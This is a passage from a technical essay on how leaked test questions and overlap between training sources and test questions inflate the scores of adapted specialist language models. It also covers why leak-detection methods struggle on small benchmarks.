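This is a harsh but rough lower bound. It is harsh because it assumes that the model would have failed every leaked question if it hadn't seen it. In the running example, a model with a true accuracy of 62% that had seen 20 questions would get an adjusted score of about 50%. The adjusted score can still be higher than the model's true accuracy, because the model keeps its marks for any leaked questions that the method missed.

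A fairer estimate divides the right answers on the other questions by the number of those questions. Qin and colleagues don't report this, but it follows from their figures for ERNIE:

| Benchmark | Original score | Leaked questions marked wrong | Leaked questions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% (71 of 73) |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% (147 of 293) |

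On OpenBookQA, the leak seems to have added only a point or two, because the questions were already easy for the model. On GPQA-Main, it seems to have added about 9 points. ERNIE scored 50% on the questions that hadn't leaked, close to the 47.5% to 50.9% that the other models scored on the full set. This supports the estimate, although the leaked questions may have been easier than the rest, and ERNIE may also have been trained on some of the remaining questions.

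ERNIE got 118 of the 155 leaked GPQA-Main questions right, or 76%. If it would have got 50% right without the leak, the recall rate r is about 0.5. So even a model that can recite a question with its answer may not use that memory when it is asked the question. At that rate, the 8-point gain in the running example would take about 40 leaked questions.

### Experiments with planted questions

Researchers who plant test questions in training data know exactly which ones a model was trained on and how often. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this with MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require written solutions. They trained models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the whole test. The models had 34 million to 344 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

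Models trained on up to about ten copies of the test scored barely better than models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, which made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text, scores jumped almost to the maximum. The same number of copies raised the scores of larger models more.

The models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell to almost zero. Training on additional fresh text weakened the memorisation. Recall was also worse at higher temperatures and for longer solutions, because one wrong word could make the model depart from the memorised text. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

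It takes far fewer copies to affect a multiple-choice test, where the model only has to prefer the right option. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, planted questions from seven benchmarks and compared the results with those on questions they had held back. For their largest model, with 1.6 billion weights, the last column gives the value of r that the formula implies:

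| Copies of each question | Accuracy | Implied recall (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | – |
| 4 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 12 | 82% | 0.63 |
| 144 | 95% | 0.90 |

Four copies added 15.5 points. But this model was trained on only about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. That ratio is a well-known rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and most developers now go far beyond it. In *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025), a model with 1.5 billion weights was trained on seven times as much text as the rule recommends. For that model, four copies added only about 1 point, and 144 copies added 19.

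The effect of leaked questions also fades as training continues. Bordt and colleagues showed a partly trained model with 7 billion weights four copies of benchmark questions, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. They then continued ordinary training for 13% of the time that remained, and the increase shrank to about 2 points. A few stray copies in the middle of a long pre-training run may therefore have little effect on the final score.

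Copies in fine-tuning data are more dangerous, because the model has less later training in which to forget them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that an open model with 7 billion weights averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks after training on three copies of them and 10,000 ordinary examples. The same model averaged 42.5% after training on 15,000 ordinary examples instead. The implied r is only about 0.2, but the score rose by 10.8 points because every question had leaked. If all 100 questions of the running example leaked in the same way, the original model's score would rise from 62 to about 69. Training without leaked questions can raise the score more, since a version trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples averaged 61.2%.

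Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a smaller proportion of near copies, mixing four for each of 125 MuSR problems into 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 13 to 17 points higher on those problems than versions trained without the copies, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125. They call this proportion realistic because they estimated a similar one for MBPP, a set of everyday programming exercises. But they found no natural copies of MuSR problems in Olmo 3's data, and a specialist set is probably more like MuSR in this respect, unless its questions ask for facts that many texts repeat.

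### Inflated scores in the same order

Contamination may matter less to someone who only wants to know which model is better. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models twice, once on the original questions from four benchmarks and once on paraphrases of them. A model that had memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

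Researchers tested a method for detecting leaks on models that others had deliberately fine-tuned on test questions. After adjusting for differences in difficulty, these models scored 19 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases. Training on the test questions just once produced a gap of 6 points. Two models trained only on the benchmark's official practice questions showed no such gap.

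Relying on this result for a new comparison is risky. The 47 models were all from the period of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and ERNIE's results suggest that some newer models were trained on many more leaked questions than their competitors. The method also misses models trained on paraphrases of the questions. Xiao and Cheng checked for this with newly written questions and still found a correlation of 0.972, but the new questions added noise of their own.

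More importantly, a ranking of 47 models of very different ability does not change easily. In the simulations, the order changed noticeably only when a leak raised the scores of half the models by about 16 points. A leak worth 7.6 points would barely change such a ranking, but it could account for nearly all of the gain in the running example. Contamination is also less likely to affect both models equally in that example, because the adapted model has had extra training that the original has not.

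### Are small sets more exposed?

A small question set fits on one page, so a single page in the training data can expose all of it. A blog post or lecture notes usually reveal only a few questions from a large benchmark. But few people copy an obscure set of 100 questions about nuclear science, while students and exam sites copy famous tests for years.

*Infini-gram mini* searched web crawls for test questions and found no clear link between the size of a question set and the share of it that appeared online. Three of the 30 problems from AIME 2024 (10%) appeared in the January 2025 crawl, but only one appeared in the next. Between the same two crawls, the number of GPQA questions found rose from four to nine, out of 448. Among the large sets, the share in the January crawl was 13.5% for MMLU and zero for HellaSwag. The age, popularity and origin of the questions seem to matter more than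 the size of the set.

ERNIE's results suggest that small sets are more exposed. It reproduced more than a third of the questions in only four benchmarks, each with fewer than 1,400 questions, and no more than 7% of any set with over 2,000. However, it reproduced none of the 500 problems in MATH-500. The test also limited the model to shorter outputs on some of the large sets, including MMLU, which made their questions harder to reproduce.

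Both studies used famous benchmarks, so their results are weak evidence about a typical hand-made set. The experiments with planted questions are a better guide. If a specialist set appears once on the web and a large model processes that page once in pre-training, the model will probably retain little of it. The risk is greater in fine-tuning, where the collection is small and the model may go through it several times. In a collection of 4,441 examples, the size that Salvi and colleagues used for first aid, one copy of a test question amounts to more than two per 10,000. That is over half the proportion that raised the MuSR scores by more than 10 points.

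## What if the system was trained on, or can look up, the questions' sources?

In a small specialist team, the same few people often write the questions, collect the field's documents and adapt the model. They use the same handbooks for all three jobs, so the adapted model may have been trained on the documents behind the questions, or be able to look them up. This is source overlap, which differs from contamination because the training data don't have to contain any test question. The team in the running example could keep its 100 questions secret and still have taken each one from a page that the adapted model searches during the test.

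The original model is not given those pages. This may make the comparison unfair, depending on how closely the pages overlap with the questions and on what the team claims.

### What a gain means in four situations

| What the adapted model has | What a gain shows |
|---|---|
| Documents that contain the facts | The model learned or found facts from the field's literature |
| The very passages from which the authors wrote the questions | The model can learn or find what those passages state |
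| Training questions made by the same method as the test | The model learned the facts, the habits of the question writer, or both |
| Prompts or documents that developers chose after seeing the test | Somebody can make the system answer these particular questions |

Any nuclear handbook contains the facts behind NuclearQA's question about neutrons. If the experts who wrote the question didn't take it from the handbook a model was trained on, a higher score after that training is good evidence that the model learned from the handbook.

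It is different if the authors went through the handbook and turned its passages into questions. Every test question then has an answer in the collection, which isn't true of users' questions. The questions also tend to repeat the wording of the passages, so a search program finds them more easily than it would for a user who describes a problem in other words. The gain that users see depends on s, the share of their questions that the documents answer:

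gain in use = s × gain when the documents have the answer + (1 − s) × gain when they don't

Suppose retrieval raises the model's score by 8 points when the documents contain the answer and lowers it by 1 point when they don't, because irrelevant passages distract the model. If the documents answer 40% of users' questions, the average gain in actual use is 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 points.

Training a model on questions generated the same way as the test questions can raise its score without improving its performance on questions written by experts. In *TRACE*, Sistla, Hathidara and colleagues (2026) trained a small Google model to choose among 8,283 software tools from the company SAP. They generated both the training examples and four of the tests from the tool catalogue. In one version of the model, the second stage of training raised the scores on those four tests by 7.5 to 20 points, but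 the score on 454 multiple-choice questions that experts had written for certification exams fell from 63.4% to 59.5%. Two other versions lost almost 8 points each on the expert questions. The expert questions cover finance and human resources more broadly, so the model may have learned about the tools while forgetting other things.

Developers who have seen the test can raise the system's score on it without realizing it. If the model fails NuclearQA's question about poison rods, they might reasonably add a document about poison rods. Doing the same for eight failed questions could produce the whole gain in the running example. Each addition may improve the system a little, but the developers won't have made similar additions for the questions that users ask next month.

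### The Swedish medical exam

In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a collection of medical texts to search while it answered questions from an exam for Swedish doctors. They report that its accuracy on 488 questions rose from 52.15% to 65.57%, and they warn readers about this gain.

The experimenters had also made the benchmark, so they knew what type of questions it contained and could add texts tailored to them. They therefore conclude only that added text can help a model answer specific questions. In their view, the experiment doesn't show that retrieval improves medical understanding or makes a model safe for clinical use. They are right, but this warning appears only in the body of the paper. The abstract reports the improvement and calls such systems a promising direction for safe implementation.

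The two percentages also seem to come from different numbers of questions. A score of 65.57% is 320 out of 488, but no whole number out of 488 gives 52.15%. That score fits 279 out of 535, the size of the full exam set. If so, Gemini's score without retrieval on the 488 questions could have been anywhere from 47.5% to 57.2%, depending on how many of the other 47 it got right, and the gain could be between 8 and 18 points. Retrieval probably did raise the score on these questions.

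Some of the gain may come from formatting. The benchmark rejects any answer that omits the option's letter, which was the models' most common formatting error. Gemini's 52% was far below the 83% of GPT-4o, an older model, so formatting errors may have lowered its score. The passages could have raised it by changing how Gemini wrote its answers, even if they added no medical knowledge.

### A benchmark from one textbook

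The textbook behind NuclearQAv2's 1,239 questions is *Introduction to Nuclear Engineering*, a standard work by John Lamarsh. Yuchi and colleagues used three methods to build it:

| Type of question | Number | Where the questions came from |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 750 | experts, and a language model working from the book's chapters |
| Numerical | 206 | the book's own exercises |
| Short answer | 283 | a language model working from the book's chapters |

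The language model was Meta's Llama 3 70B, and people screened its questions for ambiguity. Yuchi and colleagues didn't adapt any model to the book, but a nuclear engineering team might well do so and then report a gain on NuclearQAv2.

That gain would mean different things for different types of question. For the short-answer questions, the model would have trained on the same passages that Llama had used. For the numerical questions, the training text might include the exercises themselves, which is contamination, although an exercise helps less without its solution. The experts' yes-or-no questions would come closest to an ordinary test of facts, but Yuchi and colleagues kept those within the scope of the book too.

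A model can also learn a book's assumptions. One question asks how much natural uranium it takes to produce enriched fuel containing 1 kilogram of uranium-235, and the reference answer is 200 kilograms. The amount depends on how much uranium-235 the enrichment plant leaves in its waste, which the question doesn't state. For fuel enriched to 3%, it is about 183 kilograms if the waste contains 0.2% uranium-235, and 219 if it contains 0.3%. Both answers are within the benchmark's 15% tolerance. Neither would be within 5%, so with that tolerance a model that had learned the book's assumption would have an advantage over one that understood enrichment equally well but hadn't learned it.

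So a gain on NuclearQAv2 would show that the model had learned the book. That would be useful to a university that teaches from it, but a claim about the model's knowledge of nuclear engineering would need questions from other sources, such as the 100 that experts wrote for NuclearQA.

The original model may also have been trained on the book. A general model's pre-training data could easily include a well-known textbook. If so, further training on it would add less than the same training on an obscure manual.

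Llama was also one of the nine models tested, which could have given it an advantage, but it got 67% of the short-answer questions right and came seventh. It was given the passage when it wrote each question but not when it answered, and about a third of the time it failed to reproduce its own answer.

### Cardiology questions and cardiology guidelines

*Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* tested 14 models on 449 questions from ACCSAP, a programme that American cardiologists use to prepare for certification. The retrieval collection contained 14 textbooks, mostly companions to *Braunwald's Heart Disease*, and 109 guidelines and consensus statements from the American College of Cardiology and its European counterpart.

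The American College of Cardiology publishes the questions as well as many of the guidelines. According to its *Self-Assessment Programs* page, the questions come with explanations and references. The catalogue entry for its *ACCSAP* lists yearly updates to reflect new guidelines, including a 2023 guideline on chronic coronary disease. Some of the guidelines therefore probably supplied the answers. There is no sign that the College wrote questions from the Braunwald companions, although cardiology textbooks and exam questions cover many of the same topics.

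The study searched Google for the first ten words of every question, which was a sensible check for leaks. This search can't detect source overlap, however, because a guideline can contain the answer without the question's wording.

All 14 models scored higher with retrieval, nine of them significantly. These are five of them, all from 2024 or early 2025:

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain |
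|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% | 1.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% | 4.0 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% | 9.4 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0% | 72.6% | 23.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 57.5% | 32.6 points |

The weakest models gained most, as we would expect if the documents mainly supplied facts that stronger models already knew. But Llama 3.1 8B also tended to answer "A" without retrieval and stopped doing so with it, which explains part of its 33-point gain. Passages unrelated to the questions might have had the same effect, but nobody tested this.

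Retrieval has helped less where the questions and the collection had no such connection. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested two models with 4 billion weights on US medical licensing questions and found that passages from a textbook-style collection made no significant difference to either. In a study by He and colleagues, textbook passages lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by about four points. These results only weakly support the idea that a shared source accounts for some of the cardiology gains, because the questions and search programs also differed.

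The cardiology study is good evidence that access to guidelines helps models answer questions about what the guidelines recommend, which matters because cardiologists are supposed to follow them. The study is weaker evidence of a benefit in the rest of cardiology. Since the questions come with references, the researchers could report the gain separately for questions that cite a document in the collection and those that don't.

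### When overlap is the purpose

Developers of retrieval systems can fairly object that their systems are meant to find the right passage. A hospital that wants a chatbot to answer questions about its own protocols needs to know whether the chatbot finds the right one, so removing the protocols from the collection it searches would make the test pointless.

Some test makers try to ensure that a model can't answer correctly without the documents. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes DRQA, a test built on generated company documents such as emails, chats and files. Each question asks for a specific detail in them, such as a percentage, date or sum of money. Because the details are invented, a model is very unlikely to have learned them in training, so a right answer is good evidence that it used the documents.

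*RARE* (2026) offers teams a way to build retrieval tests from their own collections. According to the paper, the best-known tests use clearly distinct documents, usually with one passage that answers each question. Collections in finance, law and patents contain many nearly identical passages, so finding the right one is harder. A team could therefore get a less realistic score from a test on somebody else's documents than from one on its own.

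A system can reasonably be trained on the questions' sources, or look them up, if it only has to answer from that fixed collection. A team can test the claim "Our system correctly answers 70% of questions about these 20 handbooks" only if the system has access to the handbooks. The overlap becomes a fault when the team makes a broader claim, such as "adaptation improved the model's knowledge of nuclear science".

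Even the narrower claim can overstate how well the system works. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) describes an assistant for the documentation of Kubernetes, a program for managing software on many computers. Its author checked 5,144 questions and answers by hand, 500 of them hand-written, and threw out any question that the documentation didn't answer. This helps make good reference answers, but users will also ask questions that the documentation doesn't answer. A team could keep 20 such questions in a separate group and check whether the system responds that it can't find an answer.

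### Separating the explanations

A team that wants to make the wider claim can divide its documents before adapting the model. Suppose the running example's 100 questions come from 20 documents, five from each. The team picks ten documents at random, fine-tunes the model on those alone and asks all 100 questions. It has to divide the documents, not just the questions, because otherwise the model could be trained on one question about a paragraph and tested on another about the same paragraph.

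If the adapted model beats the original by 12 discordant questions to 4, the result might look like this:

| | Source document in training | Source document held out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 50 |
| Only the adapted model right | 8 | 4 |
| Only the original right | 1 | 3 |
| Gain | 14 points | 2 points |

The 12-point difference between the two gains has a standard error of 7.7 points, so its 95% interval runs from −3 to 27. This is weak evidence that the model learned the ten documents and little else. The team could reliably detect only a true difference of about 22 points or more, and that threshold would be higher if the model tends to do equally well or badly on all five questions from one document.

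A retrieval system allows a more sensitive test. The team can remove each question's source passage from the collection and ask the question again without retraining the model. All 100 questions are asked in both conditions, and if 16 of them are answered correctly in only one, the team can detect a difference of about 11 points. If the score falls from 70 back to 62, the gain depended on those passages. If it stays at 70, either the system found the same facts elsewhere or the gain never came from those passages.

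The team also has to remove copies of the passages, because handbooks reuse each other's text. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a similar process for removing benchmark problems from a retrieval collection. The researchers first filtered out text that shared a run of 13 tokens with a problem, then used embeddings to measure how close the remaining texts were in meaning to the problems. They treat high similarity as a diagnostic, not as direct evidence of contamination. Two texts about neutron absorption will be similar even if neither answers the question, so a person has to read the closest matches.

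Changing which documents a model sees can also help explain its retrieval score. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) found that models' F1 scores fell to about 2% without any documents, so the models clearly hadn't memorised the answers. They did significantly better with only the documents needed for the answer than with extra ones mixed in. When the researchers replaced the extra documents with random Wikipedia paragraphs, the larger models' scores rose as the number of documents increased. Similar but irrelevant passages seem to confuse models more than obviously unrelated ones do.

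Removing sources doesn't show whether a model has merely learned the style of the test. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on copies of half of a benchmark's questions could also raise the score on the other half. To check for this, the team can fine-tune a second copy of the original model, as a control, on the same number of questions in the same format but about an unrelated field, such as maritime law. If the control scores 66 on the nuclear questions, about half of the 8-point gain may have come from the format. For a retrieval system, the control is the same model given unrelated passages. This control would also have tested the gardening explanation for Llama's gain in cardiology.

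None of these designs helps if the developers choose prompts or documents to suit the test. They need a development set, a separate group of questions for trying things out. The Kubernetes assistant's author split the questions into three parts, one for training, one for choosing between configurations and one for the final evaluation. A small team could write 30 extra questions from other documents and show the developers only those. A colleague would keep the 100 test questions and run them once, after the developers had finalized the prompts and the document collection. Moëll and colleagues could have used half of their exam questions to choose texts and reported the gain on the other half.

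### DoRA

DoRA, a set of questions about defence, combines several of these precautions. Doan, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Benchmark Construction and Evaluation Framework for Specialist Domains*. They started with 40 documents and had Claude Sonnet write the training questions from one group and GPT-4o write the test questions from another. They did this to reduce "same-pipeline circularity", in which a model does well on a test because the same process produced both the test and the model's training data.

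Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the training questions, was compared with eight other systems on 1,259 test questions. It did better on six measures of how complete its answers were and how well the documents supported them, and it cut the rate of unsupported statements by more than half. The improvement persisted with a different search program.

The training and test documents were separate, so the model can't have gained by memorising the test passages unless the two groups repeated the same text. It more likely learned how to answer from passages that a search program gives it. Using two model families reduces the risk that it learned one writer's habits, but doesn't remove that risk, because both writers followed the same framework. An earlier version of the paper, *Domain-oriented RAG Assessment (DoRA)* (2026), lists the five types of task they shared: find, explain, summarize, generate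 and provide.

Doan and colleagues therefore also tested systems on questions written entirely by people. The best F1 score listed for those questions is 31.7%, compared with 56.5% on the generated test. The generated test may overstate the systems' ability, but the experts may also have asked harder questions or worded their answers differently, which lowers F1 even when a system's answer is right. The adapted model's gain over the original Llama on the expert questions is better evidence than either score, because both models answered the same questions and were scored against the same reference answers.

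## Can leakage be detected in a small set, and does secrecy prevent it?

Doan and colleagues could keep DoRA's training and test documents apart because they controlled both. A specialist team controls only the data it uses to adapt a general model. It had no say in what the model's developers trained on and usually can't inspect that data.

A tester who has the training data can search it for the questions. Otherwise, the tester has to look for traces of a leak in the model's behaviour, and how much they can check depends on their access to the model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes three levels of access: the model's weights, only the probabilities it assigns to each token, or only the text of its replies. Most hosted models gave testers only the text.

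### Searching the training data

The developers of K2-Horizon, a family of six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, searched their training data for test questions (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). A program splits each test item into a question, an answer and any accompanying passage. It looks for runs of eight tokens that also occur in a training document, extends each match token by token, and scores the overlap. Rare wording counts for more than common phrases, and short items have to match more closely than long ones. The developers deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher.

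This removed 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches, about 85% of them with MMLU or MMLU-Pro. Even in the worst-affected collection, only 26 documents in 100,000 matched. The developers acknowledge that the search doesn't find paraphrased or translated questions. For example, "How many neutrons does a uranium-238 atom contain?" and "Give the neutron count of U-238" share no run of eight tokens. *CoreEval* (2025) recounts that researchers had already exploited this weakness in 2023, using paraphrases that got past word matching and let a model with 13 billion weights score about as well as GPT-4.

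A more basic problem with such filters is that a set of 100 questions about nuclear science is unlikely to be on any developer's list. The K2-Horizon developers scanned for 208 benchmarks but deleted matches only for the 18 whose results they report. However, their training data is public, so specialists who wrote such a set could download the data and search for their own questions without showing them to anyone.

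To find paraphrases, a program has to compare meanings. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, describe how they used both kinds of search for a small model that the Chinese carmaker Xpeng built for robots and cars. In the pre-training data, they looked for shared runs of five tokens and calculated

score = 0.75 × overlap with the question + 0.25 × overlap with the answer

They counted a question as leaked if the score was at least 0.8 or the overlap with the answer alone was at least 0.5. They settled borderline cases with special rules and by hand. A page that copies a question exactly but leaves out the answer scores 0.75, just below the 0.8 threshold.

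To search by meaning, Yang and colleagues turned questions and training examples into embeddings. A language model, and then a person, checked every pair with a similarity above 0.8. The pair counted only if both items tested the same thing. But they searched only the fine-tuning data this way, so they could have missed a paraphrase anywhere in the 6.2 trillion tokens of pre-training text.

They then recalculated the model's scores without the leaked questions. The changes in the eight scores they list ranged from −1.7 points (on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems) to +2.3 (on the programming test MBPP), and they concluded that leaks had little effect. This is weak evidence, because removing questions also changes how hard the test is. The MBPP score rose, presumably because the removed questions were harder for the model than the rest. A similar difference in difficulty could hide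 the effect of a leak on another test. Any leaked questions that the search missed also still counted towards the recalculated scores.

A small team can search its own fine-tuning data much more thoroughly. Comparing 100 questions with 4,441 training examples, the size of the first-aid collection, makes 444,100 pairs. A program can rank these by similarity, and an expert can then read the five closest examples for each question, or 500 pairs in total. This is probably the most useful check for the team in the running example, because a leak at this stage would inflate the measured gain.

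### Looking for traces in the model

A tester who doesn't have the training data can measure the model's loss, which is high when the model predicts a text badly. Loss tends to be lower on text the model has trained on than on similar text that is new to it. One version of the test, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, because a memorised text should contain few very improbable tokens. These tests require access to token probabilities.

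A low loss can also mean that the text is easy to predict, so the tester needs comparison questions that are similar in difficulty and style but that the model has certainly never seen. Even then, the signal can be very faint. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2025) reviewed 50 papers and tested three of the assumptions behind such detection methods. On pre-training data, the methods could do about as badly as random guessing. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), later training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, can erase the usual loss signals.

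Another method is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and compare its replies, which should be nearly identical if it has memorised the answer. The tester needs to see only the model's text output. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tried this on models with 70 to 410 million weights after fine-tuning them on test questions. In most conditions, the method did no better than chance. Its success depended on whether the model had memorised the text word for word, and a model can benefit from a leak without doing so. Loss-based tests did better wherever any method worked.

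For multiple-choice questions, the tester can hide a wrong option and ask the model to fill it in. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Deng and colleagues in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 reproduced the hidden option exactly in more than half of the cases from MMLU. This was hard to explain without a leak. But good wrong options are often predictable. If the options for the uranium-238 question are 146, 143, 238 and a hidden number, a model that knows some physics may well guess 92, the number of protons. The test also can't detect a leak of the question and answer without the options, and it doesn't work for open questions.

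A tester can also give the model the first part of a question and see whether it completes the rest, much as Qin and colleagues let base models continue whole test files. A model can fill in a few predictable words without having seen the question, and may fail to fill in most of the text even if it has seen it. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines both kinds of error.

Oren and colleagues proposed a leakage test in 2023 that controls the rate of false positives. A model that trained on a benchmark file may have learned the order of its questions. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in, say, 99 random orders. If the model did not train on the file and the published order is arbitrary, that order has only a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*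 (2026) describes the method's control over false positives as provable.

The guarantee holds only if the order is arbitrary. If the questions follow the order of a textbook's chapters, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having been trained on the test. The method also misses leaks in which the model was trained on the questions one by one or in a different order, for example if a developer shuffled the fine-tuning examples. It also requires token probabilities. Oren and colleagues reported that it worked on test sets as small as 1,000 questions, which is ten times the size of the set in the running example. A team that plans to publish its set can make the test possible by shuffling the questions first.

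### How reliable are the tests?

Most of these methods did well in the experiments that introduced them, where the researchers usually had a lot of text and knew exactly what the model had trained on. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three newer methods on 25 models under more realistic conditions. The methods were right in only 201 of 335 cases (60%).

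LLM Dataset Inference, the most successful of the three, adds up many weak loss signals over a whole question set and compares the total with that of an unseen set. It worked on several large collections of text. But when Zarzecki and colleagues used each benchmark's test questions as the unseen set, the method wrongly identified practice questions from MMLU and the reading test DROP as training data for all three sizes of the open model OLMo 2. They suggest that the test questions differed from the practice questions in difficulty or style.

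Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses text written by a language model in place of an unseen set. When that model had learned from 2,000 documents, its text was easy to distinguish from the real documents, and the method was right in 12 of 32 cases. The method was right in 23 when the model had learned from nearly the whole collection. GSM8K's 1,319 test questions were too few to run it.

CoDeC shows the model another question from the same set before measuring how well it predicts a given question. The extra question usually helps a model predict unfamiliar material, but helps little or even hurts if the model has already learned the set. The method could roughly distinguish pre-training sources from benchmarks that the developers had used only for testing. But it gave nearly the same scores to the parts of a dataset that a model had trained on and the parts it hadn't.

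The results for medical models are the closest to a specialist team's situation. Zarzecki and colleagues tested leak detection on seven of them, using the practice and test questions of two medical benchmarks. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 18 of 28 cases and CoDeC in 11. Always answering "no leak" would have been right in 14. LLM Dataset Inference also failed to detect that any of the seven had trained on the practice questions of MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam.

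Landgrebe and Smith cite Nourbakhsh and colleagues' 2026 systematic review of 55 studies, which also concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable across different types of leak, levels of access and stages of training. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (2025), a thesis from Vienna, found that no tested method could reliably tell mathematics problems that a model had seen in pre-training from new ones, and that combining the methods hardly helped. It suggests that problems encountered by chance in pre-training may leave much fainter traces than those used in fine-tuning.

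### How large a leak can 100 questions reveal?

A detection test, like a comparison of two models, can fail for lack of questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate how large a leak has to be before a test is likely to notice it. Let e be the distance between the average detector score of leaked and clean questions, in standard deviations of the clean questions' scores, and let m be the number of questions. For 80% power and a 5% rate of false alarms,

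smallest detectable leaked share ≈ 2.49 ÷ (e × √m)

This assumes the tester knows the average for clean questions. If the tester has to estimate it from an equally large group of clean questions, the effective m is half as large.

Shihab and colleagues measured the distance by training a model with 160 million weights on four copies of each of 200 reading questions. It was about 1.0 for exact copies, 0.7 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with the words in a different order. For these three cases, the formula gives the following smallest detectable shares:

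| What leaked | 100 questions and 100 clean ones | 1,000 questions and 1,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 35% | 11% |
| Paraphrases | 50% | 16% |
| Copies with shuffled words | 80% | 25% |

So even if 20 of the 100 questions in the running example had leaked word for word, enough to produce almost the entire reported gain, this test would probably miss it. A larger model might retain clearer traces, but the formula underestimates how many questions are needed when sets are small. In nine experiments, Shihab and colleagues tested sets of the size it prescribed for 80% power. The actual power ranged from 1% to 74%, and the sets typically needed to be about 1.7 times as large.

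They also developed a method that gives a guaranteed minimum for the share of questions that leaked. To certify a leak of 10 to 20%, it would need groups of roughly 3,500 to 79,000 questions.

A small set is more useful when clean models rarely produce the trace. Suppose a clean model can guess a hidden wrong option exactly 10% of the time. A score of 16 or more out of 100 would be suspicious. If 20 of the questions leaked and the model recalls half of their hidden options, it would have a more than 80% chance of scoring at least 16. But the tester has to know that the rate for a clean model is 10% and not 15%, and that rate depends on how predictable the options are.

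### Writing a twin set

The most direct test is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 with GSM1k, about 1,200 new problems written to match GSM8K. Accuracy fell by up to 8% for some models, but many leading models showed little sign of a drop. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation explains part of the drop.

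With more than 1,000 problems in each set, a comparison at around 70% accuracy can reliably detect a gap of about 5 points. For two separate sets of 100 questions, the same calculation gives

2.8 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) = 18 points

For a leak to raise the original model's score from 62% to 80%, the model would have to recall the answers to nearly half of the questions. A leak big enough to explain the whole 8-point gain would usually go undetected, so failing to find a gap is weak evidence that there was no leak. Adding more new questions doesn't help much, because chance still affects the score on the first 100. Even with an unlimited twin set, the detection threshold would be about 13 points.

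Pairing each original question with a similar new one works better. The uranium-238 question could be paired with one asking for the number of neutrons in plutonium-239, which a model that has memorised "146" would get wrong. If a model gets exactly one of the two questions right in 22% of the pairs, 100 new questions are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 13 points between its scores on the original and new questions.

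A model can also score lower on the new set because the new questions are harder. The team can check for this by giving both sets to a model known to be clean, such as an open model released before the questions existed. Suppose the adapted model scores 70% on the old set and 58% on the new one, a drop of 12 points. If the clean model drops from 62% to 52%, the new set is probably about 10 points harder, which leaves only 2 points to attribute to a leak. Comparing the two drops also reduces the effect of chance, since both models answered the same questions. If the models disagree on 16% of the questions in each set, the threshold falls from 18 points to about 16.

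Shihab and colleagues' experiment shows why the clean model matters. When they trained their model on the answers and explanations without the questions, its loss seemed to show a weak trace of the leak, but so did the loss of a copy given the same additional training without any leaked material.

In the running example, the original model can serve as the clean one if the team is worried only about its own adaptation data. The team must then check whether the 8-point gain also appears on the new questions. If the gain there were only 2 points, the 6-point difference could still easily be luck, but the team should be much less confident that the adapted model is better.

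*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result that holds only for a particular method and level of access. For a small set, the report should also state the smallest leak the test could have detected. Even a correct result applies only to the models tested, because a later model may be trained on a newer copy of the web.

### Keeping the questions out of training data

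Because detection is weak, prevention matters more. The safest method is to keep the questions private and test only models that run on the team's own computers.

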